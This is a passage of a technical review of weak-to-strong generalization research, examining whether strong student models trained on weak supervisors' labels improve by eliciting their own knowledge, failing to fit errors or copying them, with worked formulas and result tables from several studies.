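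The gain disappeared because the added line made the supervisor's errors easy to copy. The student knew as much science as before, and the same labels were wrong. It is also fair to describe this as a change of task, since "repeat the stated opinion" now fits the labels better than answering the science question does, and the student can do both.

So elicitation alone is not a sufficient explanation, because whether the labels bring out what the student knows also depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. This is compatible with the more moderate version of elicitation, in which labels select among features the student already has.

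These experiments are much less helpful for choosing between misfit and copying. Both explanations predict little or no gain when the student can easily learn the mistakes, and a large gain when the mistakes are random. The fast overfitting on long questions fits copying slightly better, since those students could evidently represent the mistakes and took only a little time to learn them.

### Does similarity predict the gain?

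Researchers can't choose which mistakes a real supervisor makes, but some supervisors' mistakes are more like the student's than others. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this similarity predicts the gain. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks using the confidence loss.

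Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the similarity measure has to correct for that. For yes/no questions, its basic form is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, it is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If the models actually agree on 86% of questions, their similarity is (0.86 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.6. Goel and colleagues used a version that takes the models' probabilities into account, and measured it before the student's weak-to-strong training.

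Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But gain was measured from the student's own starting accuracy, not from the supervisor's accuracy. A student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain, whatever form the mistakes take. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35. It was still statistically significant, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gain.

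The correlation also mostly compares tasks rather than supervisors, because similarity barely changed from one pair of models to another on a given task. Goel and colleagues also dropped three weaker supervisors after some of their students got worse, and they note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. The result fits the view that the form of the mistakes matters, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments that changed the mistakes directly.

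### Knowledge that only the supervisor has

Goel and colleagues suggest another source of gains, which they call complementary knowledge. A small model may know some things that a larger one doesn't, and its labels could pass them on. To look for this, they split the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model answered correctly, and measured the weakly trained student's accuracy on each group:

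| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | about 97% | 42.2% |
| **Supervisor wrong** | 71.9% | about 12% |

The 71.9% is good evidence for elicitation. The supervisor was wrong on all of these questions, so the student must have answered them from what it knew. Goel and colleagues interpret the 42.2% as knowledge transferred from the supervisor, since the ceiling model got the questions behind it wrong. They put the random part of such a figure at 10–12%, because about that share of answers changed when they finetuned a model on a different half of the data.

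That allowance may be far too small. The ceiling models were 86.3% accurate on average, so they got 13.7% of questions wrong. If retraining changes 11% of their answers but leaves their accuracy the same, half of those changes (5.5% of all answers) must be from wrong to right. A retrained ceiling model would then correct about 40% of the first one's mistakes without any help from a supervisor. The stronger models may have been more stable than this, but the natural comparison is a second ceiling model's accuracy on the same questions rather than 12%.

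Even at face value, the questions that only the supervisor gets right add little to the student's accuracy. Counting a question as solved if either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets it right raises the ceiling by 2.9 points, so these questions make up 2.9% of the test. If the student answers 42.2% of them correctly, they add about 1.2 points to its accuracy. The questions that only the ceiling model gets right make up about 10% of the test and add about 7 points.

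The student followed its supervisor more closely on the questions it had trained on. When the ceiling model was right and the supervisor was wrong, the student answered 56% of training questions correctly, compared with 71.9% of new ones. The student had therefore memorised some of the supervisor's labels, and this did not carry over to other questions.

### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

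If the form of the mistakes matters this much, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best choice. Li and Cai study the choice among several supervisors for a student trained by a linear method. They judge each supervisor by the student's squared error after learning from it.

In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. For instance, the supervisors' error might be 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the student might have an unavoidable error of 2. If the student can't represent the direction with the larger error, it inherits only the smaller one, and its error is 3. If it can't represent the direction with the smaller error, it inherits only the larger one, and its error is 6, which is worse than the supervisors'.

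The same reasoning applies to mixing several supervisors' labels. The usual approach gives more weight to the more accurate supervisors. It can therefore give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large mistakes the student would have filtered out and whose other mistakes are tiny. Li and Cai prove that a student trained this way can have an avoidable error any number of times larger than that of a student trained with the best weighting.

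Finding the best weighting requires some correct labels, because the supervisors' predictions alone don't reveal which part of their error the student will inherit. The number needed may be modest. With *m* supervisors, *n* correct labels and unlimited unlabelled data, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

*v*² · (*m* − 1) / *n*

where *v*² is an upper limit on the mean square of the correct labels. For five supervisors and 400 correct labels, that is 1% of *v*². The number of features the student has doesn't enter into it.

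Li and Cai also simulated a group of supervisors and ranked them by accuracy and by value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors differ as much as the ones they constructed.

### Training only on labels that seem reliable

Researchers can also keep the same supervisor and remove its mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried training the student on only the 5–20% of examples in each class where the weak model was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70–80%.

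Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a better filter in *Trust Functions*. On a separate dataset with known answers, they train a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether a weak label is correct. They then apply the network to new data and train the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

The clearest result is on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life, with OLMo2-1B supervising OLMo2-13B. The supervisor scored 43.1% and the untrained student 73.8%. Training raised the student to 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with an equal number of trusted labels, and 81.2% with correct labels. The supervisor's mistakes therefore caused nearly all of the gap between training on random weak labels and training on correct ones.

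PGR would have made training on random weak labels look more effective than it was. Measured from the supervisor's 43.1%, the student trained on those labels has a PGR of 0.83, but the untrained student already had a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead report a method's improvement over the untrained student as a share of the improvement from training on correct labels. By that measure, random weak labels recovered 12% and trusted labels 96%.

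Trusted labels didn't always work so well. On chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B reached 41.5% with them and 54.5% with correct labels. The filter also needs a labelled dataset of a similar kind, and it worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Filtering also changes which examples the student sees, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, with Qwen3-0.6B supervising Qwen3-14B. The student scored 44.1% with trusted labels, 38.1% with random weak labels and 39.9% with correct labels for random puzzles. When they kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage over correct labels came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only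 35.9%, so difficulty doesn't explain the advantage at this size.

The student scored 38.1% even though its supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. If the supervisor's training labels were about that accurate, more than nine in ten were wrong, yet the student came within two points of the score it reached with correct labels. The untrained student scored 0% in this set-up, so training presumably taught it how to give its answer, which it can learn from wrong moves nearly as well as from right ones. This is close to the strongest form of elicitation. The result also fits the others, since a very weak player's chess mistakes are probably scattered over many different moves and hard to copy.

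### Human mistakes

The tests that directly changed the supervisor's mistakes used artificial ones, and people may make different kinds of mistakes. Studies of noisy labels suggest that human mistakes are easier to learn than random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared networks trained on human labels for small photographs with networks trained on artificial errors at the same rate. The networks memorised the human errors more easily, which the paper attributes to people mislabelling images that are misleading or ambiguous. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) notes that people labelling the same image collection often labelled deer as horses, the most similar other class.

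*AlleNoise* (2024) found a similar pattern in text. Its classifiers memorised almost none of the simplest artificial errors and 2–8% of the more elaborate ones, but considerably more of the real errors. None of these studies trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels, but they suggest that the large gains seen with randomly flipped labels are a poor guide to the gains under human supervision.

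They don't show whether a strong model would copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues think it might, because developers pretrain language models on text written by people, and future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. They suggest using eight- or nine-year-olds as supervisors for today's strongest models. If a small model as accurate as the children labelled the same questions, any difference between the two students would come from the form of the mistakes.

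## Changing what the student knows while the supervision stays the same or disappears

The reverse experiment keeps the supervisor's labels and changes what the student knows. If students improved only by failing to fit their supervisors' mistakes, knowing more about the task would help only if it made those mistakes harder to fit. A more drastic version removes the supervisor, so there are no supervisor mistakes to copy or fail to fit. Any improvement must then come from the student, the training procedure, or the way people describe the task.

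### Reading the replies without the ratings

Burns and colleagues added a step before weak-to-strong training on reward modelling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Each item in the dataset contains a conversation and at least two possible replies, which people had compared. In the added step, called generative finetuning, the researchers ignored the comparisons and trained the student to predict the text of every reply. They hoped this would make the quality of a reply more salient to the student, much as a model trained on many online reviews comes to represent sentiment without sentiment labels.

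The student then learned from weak labels as before, and PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. Generative finetuning also improves models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues calculated PGR using a ceiling model that had also been finetuned on the replies. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 70% and the student scores 61%, for a PGR of 0.1. If finetuning on the replies raises the ceiling to 72% and the student to 63%, PGR is 3/12, or 0.25, compared with 0.3 if the old ceiling were used.

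Stopping training at peak accuracy, which requires correct labels to identify, raised PGR to about 30–40%. So students that had seen the replies still lost accuracy later in training, presumably because they copied the supervisor's mistakes.

The student was trained on the worst replies as well as the best, so this step should not have revealed which ones people preferred. But people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, and the student could have learned from them what good replies look like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak and suggest repeating the experiment using only replies from weaker models.

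### Students from different stages of pretraining

In Yao and colleagues' experiment, only students from later pretraining checkpoints outperformed the supervisor, which is hard to explain by misfit alone. A model early in pretraining has few useful features, so it probably fails to fit many of the supervisor's labels, but it cannot express the correct answers either. In Li and Cai's formula, the student gains when it cannot express the supervisor's errors but loses when it cannot express part of the truth. Pretraining can reduce that loss even if the supervisor's errors remain just as hard to fit.

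Yao and colleagues also offer a theory of why pretraining matters. In their model, inputs vary more along one direction, *v*, than along any other, and the correct answer depends on how far an input lies along a target direction θ. They represent pretraining as finding *v* from unlabelled inputs, which helps if *v* is close to θ. But unlabelled inputs don't show which end of *v* should count as positive, so the weak labels are used to choose it. The student then trains on those labels, starting from *v*.

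If the student starts close enough to θ, its expected squared distance from θ after *T* steps is at most

(1 − *r*)^*T* · *D*₀ + [1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*] · *D*∞

plus a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. Here *D*₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region where the theorem applies, and *r* is a small number that depends on the step size. As training continues, the bound falls from *D*₀ to *D*∞, a floor that is higher when the weak labels are more biased.

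This bound limits how far the student can be from the truth, but it doesn't compare the student's error with the supervisor's. For the three activation functions that Yao and colleagues worked through, it guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of θ, depending on the function. Pretraining must therefore have found the target almost exactly for the guarantee to apply. In simulations, starting points up to about 50 degrees away also worked.

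A longer simulation of 2,000 steps supports both the elicitation and copying explanations. Students that pretraining had placed near θ quickly outperformed the supervisor, but with further training on the weak labels they slowly drifted back towards its level of error. Students with a poor start never outperformed it.

### Labels from the student itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor and had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. It gives each set a score:

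score = α · Σ log P(label | its input and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and record how probable the model finds that example's label. If the labels mark which solutions to maths problems are correct, a model that can recognise correct solutions should find each label easy to predict. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels predictable, which the penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent. An example of a contradiction is labelling reply A better than reply B and also B better than A. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between mutual predictability and the penalty.

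There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and favours unlabelled ones with a logical connection to those it has labelled.
3. It puts the other labelled examples in the prompt and takes the label that the model finds most probable.
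4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and chooses the one with the highest score.
5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks over time, so the search becomes less and less willing to accept a worse set.

The search takes two to four rounds per example on average. Wen and colleagues then finetune the model on the resulting labels. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with the 8-billion-parameter version for maths and the 70-billion version for judging whether answers were true and which of two chat replies was more helpful and harmless. They also tried labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a commercial model already trained extensively on human feedback.

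| Task | Prompt only | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 48% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| True or false answers | 60% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Better chat reply | 50% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | not given | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels wherever the two could be compared. It did better than human labels on chat replies, but that comparison slightly favours ICM. Each human training label came from one person, while each test answer was the majority vote of four, so the training labels contained individual disagreements that the test had averaged out.

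The gender task tests a skill that people are poor at. The model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and must pick the one more likely to be by a man. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, compared with about 80% for ICM. The model evidently had more ability than examples labelled by the annotators brought out.

The random starting labels contributed little. Even when Wen and colleagues made all of them wrong, accuracy on true or false answers fell only moderately. These experiments are the best evidence so far that a model can contain nearly all the knowledge it needs and that training can bring it out without a supervisor. They don't show that ordinary weak-to-strong finetuning works the same way, because ICM searches specifically for labels that are coherent according to the student's own predictions.

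One comparison seems to conflict with the earlier finding that students learn most from labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that the model did worse with randomly placed mistakes than with ICM's labels, although both sets were equally accurate. However, they put the labels in a prompt, where there may be too few examples for random mistakes to average out. ICM's mistakes are also ones the model tends to make anyway, so copying them may do little harm, whereas copying another model's mistakes can make it miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

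### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

The 70-billion-parameter model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but it had no information that the researchers wanted poems judged this way. Its concept of a good poem was unrelated to the sun, so no amount of searching for coherent labels could reveal this arbitrary preference.

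On the other tasks, people supplied this information through the prompt. A phrase such as "more helpful and harmless" refers to a concept the model already connects with those words. It also specifies which label is which. In Yao and colleagues' theory, the weak labels resolve this same ambiguity. ICM works without labels, but it still depends on people to name the concept and check that the model applies it as they intended.

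### Rewards that contain no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the training procedure but made its feedback useless. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the normal procedure, a model writes several answers to a maths question, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In one version, they instead gave each answer a 50% chance of a reward of 1, regardless of what it said. In another, they rewarded answers that matched a wrong solution.

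The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was pretrained with a focus on mathematics. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with wrong or random rewards. A reward that carries no information about the question can therefore produce most of the usual improvement, but only in some models.

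It is surprising that random rewards have any effect, since they should push each answer up as often as down. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how much each word's probability can change in one update. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never restrains its rise. This biases training towards whatever the model is already likely to write.

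For Qwen2.5-Math, that included writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90% contained code. This increase could account for only about half of the gain from random rewards. If every answer had used code and been correct 60.9% of the time, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%.

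### Memory or ability?

The model may also have been recalling answers it had seen before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and reached the correct answer to 53.6% without seeing the full question, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered only 2% correctly. The MATH-500 problems had almost certainly leaked into its pretraining data.

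Shao and colleagues' own results fit this objection. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, written after the cutoff for the models' training data, rewards other than correct ones changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

To rule out memorisation, *Reasoning or Memorization?* also tested the models on randomly generated arithmetic. With correct rewards, Qwen steadily improved until it did better than the best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement. But the model almost never got an answer exactly right at the start, so random rewards may have failed either because it had no memorised answers to bring out or because it had too little ability.

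In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by looking for tasks that the models could often solve given many attempts, but whose test questions they could not complete when shown only a fragment. Random rewards still helped on some of these tasks. The last column shows the improvement from random rewards as a share of the improvement from correct ones. KOR-Bench contains reasoning problems meant to depend little on prior knowledge, and SynLogic contains artificial logic puzzles.

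| Model and task | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench operations | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KOR-Bench operations | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench counterfactuals | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% | 21% |
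| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% | none |

The results on KOR-Bench operations suggest that random rewards can work without leaked answers, even with Llama. But familiarity with the task doesn't predict the size of the effect very well. *Mirage or Method?* classes counterfactuals as a task that suits Qwen, and SynLogic as a task that doesn't. Random rewards still achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement on both.

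Some of these gains may also be superficial. Rewarding Qwen only for putting its answer in the right format raised its score on KOR-Bench operations by 10 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that much of Qwen2.5-Math's apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to a chat format absent from its pretraining data. Before the additional training, the model scored considerably higher without that format. Ordinary weak-to-strong training could produce similarly superficial gains.

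### What the student still needs from a supervisor

The student alone can produce anywhere from nearly all of the gain to none of it. With ICM, the model gained about 97% as much on true or false answers as it did with correct labels. On the poems it gained nothing, because nobody had told it which concept to use.

Even a weak supervisor can supply that information, unless its mistakes consistently point to a different concept. In the earlier example, picking one of 1,000 distinctions takes about ten bits, or ten yes/no answers that each halve the list. A label that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 bits, so roughly 340 labels could in principle be enough. A million distinctions would need only twice as many. A good written description might identify the right distinction without any labels.

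Teaching a missing skill takes much more. On SynLogic, correct rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while random rewards raised it only to 10.2%. Wen and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained reward models based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 comparisons, human labels worked better than ICM on average. On two difficult test sets, the model trained on human labels was 66% accurate, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. The model may have learned something new from the labels, or the labels may have brought out knowledge that ICM's search missed.

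A weak supervisor can't easily provide this kind of help, because its labels are least reliable where the student most needs correct answers. By contrast, the Claude 4 Sonnet labels were good enough for Anthropic to use in production, and SynLogic's rewards came from a program that could check every answer.

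## What each explanation predicts for harder tasks, and what has been measured

A weak supervisor makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where people also most need the student to do better. Suppose a set of yes/no questions is half easy and half hard, and the supervisor answers 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly, or 70% overall. Any of the three explanations could account for a student that scores above 70% on the whole set, but they predict different results on the hard half.

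If training only brings out what the student knows, the easy half should be enough to identify the concept, and the student should then apply it to the hard half as well as its knowledge allows. This holds only if the hard questions involve the same concept and the student can answer them. A model that can recognise valid proofs in school algebra may be unable to check one in number theory, even if the labels make it clear that it should judge validity.

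Under the misfit explanation, the student's answers on hard questions depend on whether it can tell which questions are hard. If it can't, and the mistakes follow no other pattern, about 70% of the labels are correct in any large group it can pick out, so it fits them best by answering every question correctly. If it can, it fits the hard half slightly better by giving wrong answers, because 55% of those labels are wrong. A capable model presumably has some sense of which questions are hard, and being right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones is a simple pattern. If the supervisor had been right on 55% of the hard questions, correct answers would have been the best fit even for a student that could identify them. When there are many possible answers, as in chess, a supervisor can be wrong most of the time without doing much harm, provided its wrong answers are scattered.

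The copying explanation predicts the worst outcome. With enough training, the student's accuracy should fall to 45% on the hard half and barely change on the easy half.

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, student models correctly answered most of the questions that only the supervisor got wrong, so students don't always fail where their supervisors do. A tougher test would use questions that are also hard for the student.

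### Chess, where larger students recovered less

The website Lichess measures the difficulty of chess puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the person trying to solve it. It gives both an Elo rating, the usual measure of a chess player's strength.

Burns and colleagues found that PGR was near zero with the weakest supervisors and that, for any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. PGR fell partly because larger models have higher ceilings. If the supervisor scores 20% and the student 30%, PGR is 0.4 with a ceiling of 45% but only 0.2 with a ceiling of 70%. But students' accuracy also levelled off as they got larger, and may even have started to fall.

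This fits poorly with the elicitation explanation, which predicts that students who know more will gain more. Larger models did know more about chess, since their accuracy without finetuning rose with size. But the weak labels suppressed part of what some students knew.

Copying would explain the suppression, but larger students agreed with their supervisors less. A speculative explanation for both findings is that the weak moves indicated what standard of play to predict. A model pretrained on game records has to predict the moves of players of differing strength, so it might respond to weak moves by playing weakly in its own way, without reproducing the supervisor's particular mistakes.

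Chess does not always produce a low PGR. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess student reached a PGR of about 0.95 even though its supervisor was very weak. The student had scored 0% before training, so it had no accessible skill for the weak labels to suppress.

### Several small steps instead of one large one

PGR in chess was higher for small gaps, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in stages, a method called bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for a third, which labelled them for the largest. Each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

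Suppose the supervisor scores 20%, and the three larger models have ceilings of 35%, 50% and 65%. If a single large step recovers 10% of the gap, the largest model reaches 24.5%. If each small step recovers 40% of its gap, the three students reach 26%, 35.6% and 47.4% in turn, so the overall PGR is about 0.61.

Those figures are invented, but bootstrapping also raised PGR in the real experiments, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. In preliminary experiments on other tasks, it brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. That makes sense because PGR on those tasks rose or stayed roughly level as the gap widened, so there was little to gain from smaller steps.

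The largest model started with the same knowledge of chess whether or not it was trained in stages, so its improvement must have come from better labels. On language tasks, very poor labels were often enough to point the student towards the right concept. Label quality mattered much more in chess, either because the student was learning from the labels or because better labels suppressed less of what it already knew.

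### Correct labels for easy examples only

Another approach is to train the student only on examples easy enough to label correctly. The student then has no supervisor mistakes to copy or fail to fit, so the misfit and copied-error explanations don't apply. If the student already has the required knowledge, easy examples should be enough to bring it out.

Burns and colleagues finetuned models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles of all ratings. Finetuning raised average accuracy, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, finetuning left accuracy about the same or slightly lower.

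This is a problem for any claim that learning the concept on easy cases automatically brings out skill on hard ones. The task was always to find the best move, and every label was correct. The models may have lacked the skill to solve the hardest puzzles, or the easy puzzles may have brought out something narrower than the intended concept, such as a preference for obvious captures and checks. The ratings are also imperfect, because they measure how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first.

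Language tasks gave more encouraging results. Burns and colleagues rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that got it right, provided all larger models did too. They then trained models on equal numbers of correctly labelled examples, varying the maximum difficulty. Models trained only on easier examples were generally less accurate, even though the labels contained no errors. But large models trained only on easy examples often performed well.

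Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used human measures of difficulty such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. With school science questions, for instance, easy meant grades 3 to 5 and hard meant grade 8. With arithmetic word problems, easy meant two or three steps and hard meant six to eleven. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

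supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 58% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones. Training on easy examples then recovers 80% of the gap between the first and last scores. In experiments with Llama 2, mostly the 70-billion-parameter version, the share recovered was usually between 70% and 100%. This held for several kinds of training, including prompts with eight or ten examples.

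Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data brings out knowledge and skills that the model already has, at every level of difficulty. This interpretation is reasonable, because eight easy examples could hardly teach a model to solve harder problems. But a high score on this measure means only that training on hard examples would not have helped much more. The model may still fail many hard questions, and in the example above it gets 42% of them wrong.

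The chess models would score zero or less on the same measure, provided that training on hard puzzles helps at all. The contrast may be partly due to the size of the gap in difficulty. A puzzle rated 2000 is much further from one rated 800 than an eighth-grade science question is from a fifth-grade one, and Hase and colleagues report that performance may start to decline when the gap is large enough.

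### Judging solutions instead of writing them

A model trained on easy problems might recognise a good solution to a hard problem even if it can't reliably solve hard problems itself. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard.

Sun and colleagues first trained models to write solutions. The best 34-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% when it trained on problems of all levels and 32.2% when it trained only on the easy ones. These scores cover the whole test, about 55% of which is hard. If the entire difference came from the hard problems, training only on easy ones lowered the score on hard problems by about six points. When the same model trained on a lower-quality set of solutions, the two scores were 25.6% and 24.8%. Sun and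 colleagues suggest that the model learned only the format of an answer from the poorer solutions, but learned principles of problem solving from the better ones. If so, training only on easy examples lowers performance a little when training brings out what the model can already do, and more when it teaches something new.

They then trained a second model, again using only easy problems, to judge whether each step of a solution was correct. For each hard problem, the first model wrote many solutions, and each counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the second model's score. This was clearly more accurate than a simple majority vote. Sun and colleagues also used the second model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The resulting model, with human supervision only on easy problems, outperformed models trained on problems of all levels, whether those had learned from written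 solutions or from rewards for correct final answers.

So the judge's skill carried over to harder problems better than the solver's did. This supports elicitation for tasks like reward modelling, where a model also judges answers. But mathematics may be a favourable case, because a hard solution often consists of steps that are individually easy to check, while a brilliant chess move may not break down into such steps.

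### Supervisors labelling unfamiliar data

In the easy-to-hard experiments, people could label the easy examples correctly. But a supervisor will often have to label data unlike its training data, such as scans from a new machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on one kind of data and had them label a different kind for the student.

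The first experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a version of it with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Supervisors trained on clean images labelled the corrupted ones, and students trained on those labels did worse than their supervisors on 11 of the 19 kinds. Copying can't fully explain this, because a perfect copy would do as well as its supervisor, so the students must have made mistakes of their own.

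The elicitation explanation does not easily account for some of the other image results. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the supervisor scored 43.8%, the student 46.8%, and a student trained on correct labels 94.8%. Both students trained only a linear layer on the same frozen features, so those features contained nearly everything the task required, but the weak labels brought out very little of it. By contrast, on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the supervisor scored 54.9%, the student 66.8%, and the student trained on correct labels 74.5%, a PGR of about 0.61.

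The effect was smaller on text. When supervisors labelled product reviews by people whose reviews they had not trained on, PGR for a student with 7 billion parameters was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for familiar reviewers. When supervisors trained to judge which replies were more helpful had to judge which were less harmful, PGR was 0.22, almost the same as the 0.23 for supervisors trained on harmlessness. But the students in the unfamiliar settings had more training examples, three times as many for harmlessness, so these figures probably understate how much unfamiliar data lowers PGR.

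Some of the supervisors' mistakes were accidental. Supervisors that differed only in their random starting points varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Averaging the predictions of three supervisors raised mean PGR on the three unfamiliar image datasets from 0.02 to 0.10. Jeon and colleagues then developed a method called RAVEN, which learns how much weight to give each supervisor:

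1. The student first trains only on examples where all supervisors agree, with equal weight for each.
2. It then trains on all examples, alternating between updating itself and adjusting the weights so that the combined labels fit its own predictions better.

The method usually gave the most accurate supervisor the highest weight, although it did not use correct labels to choose the weights. Mean PGR rose to 0.16 with three supervisors, but more than four fifths of the gap remained. Most of the shortfall therefore probably came from mistakes the supervisors shared, which no weighting can remove.

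### Easy and hard cases in different proportions

Hard cases are often also rare. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may rely on the background and mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when the share of such cases differs between the supervisor's data and the student's.

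Their theory covers linear models in which both supervisor and student can express the correct answer. Let *a* be the share of unusual cases in the supervisor's training data, *b* their share in the student's, and *t* their share in the test. In the simplest case, the student has unlimited weak labels and represents backgrounds in a completely different way from its supervisor. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

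supervisor: *k* + *m*(*t* − *a*)²

student: 1 + *m*(*b* − *a*)²

Here *k* is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features that the supervisor mixes up with the animal's features. The other constant, *m*, measures how different the usual and unusual backgrounds look to the supervisor.

With *k* = 2, *m* = 20, *a* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its data has the same share of unusual cases as the supervisor's, but 2.8 if the share in the student's data is only 0.1. In the second case, the student does worse than its supervisor even with unlimited labels. The student can't represent the supervisor's background features, so it attributes their average effect in its own data to the animal, and that average changes with the mix of cases.

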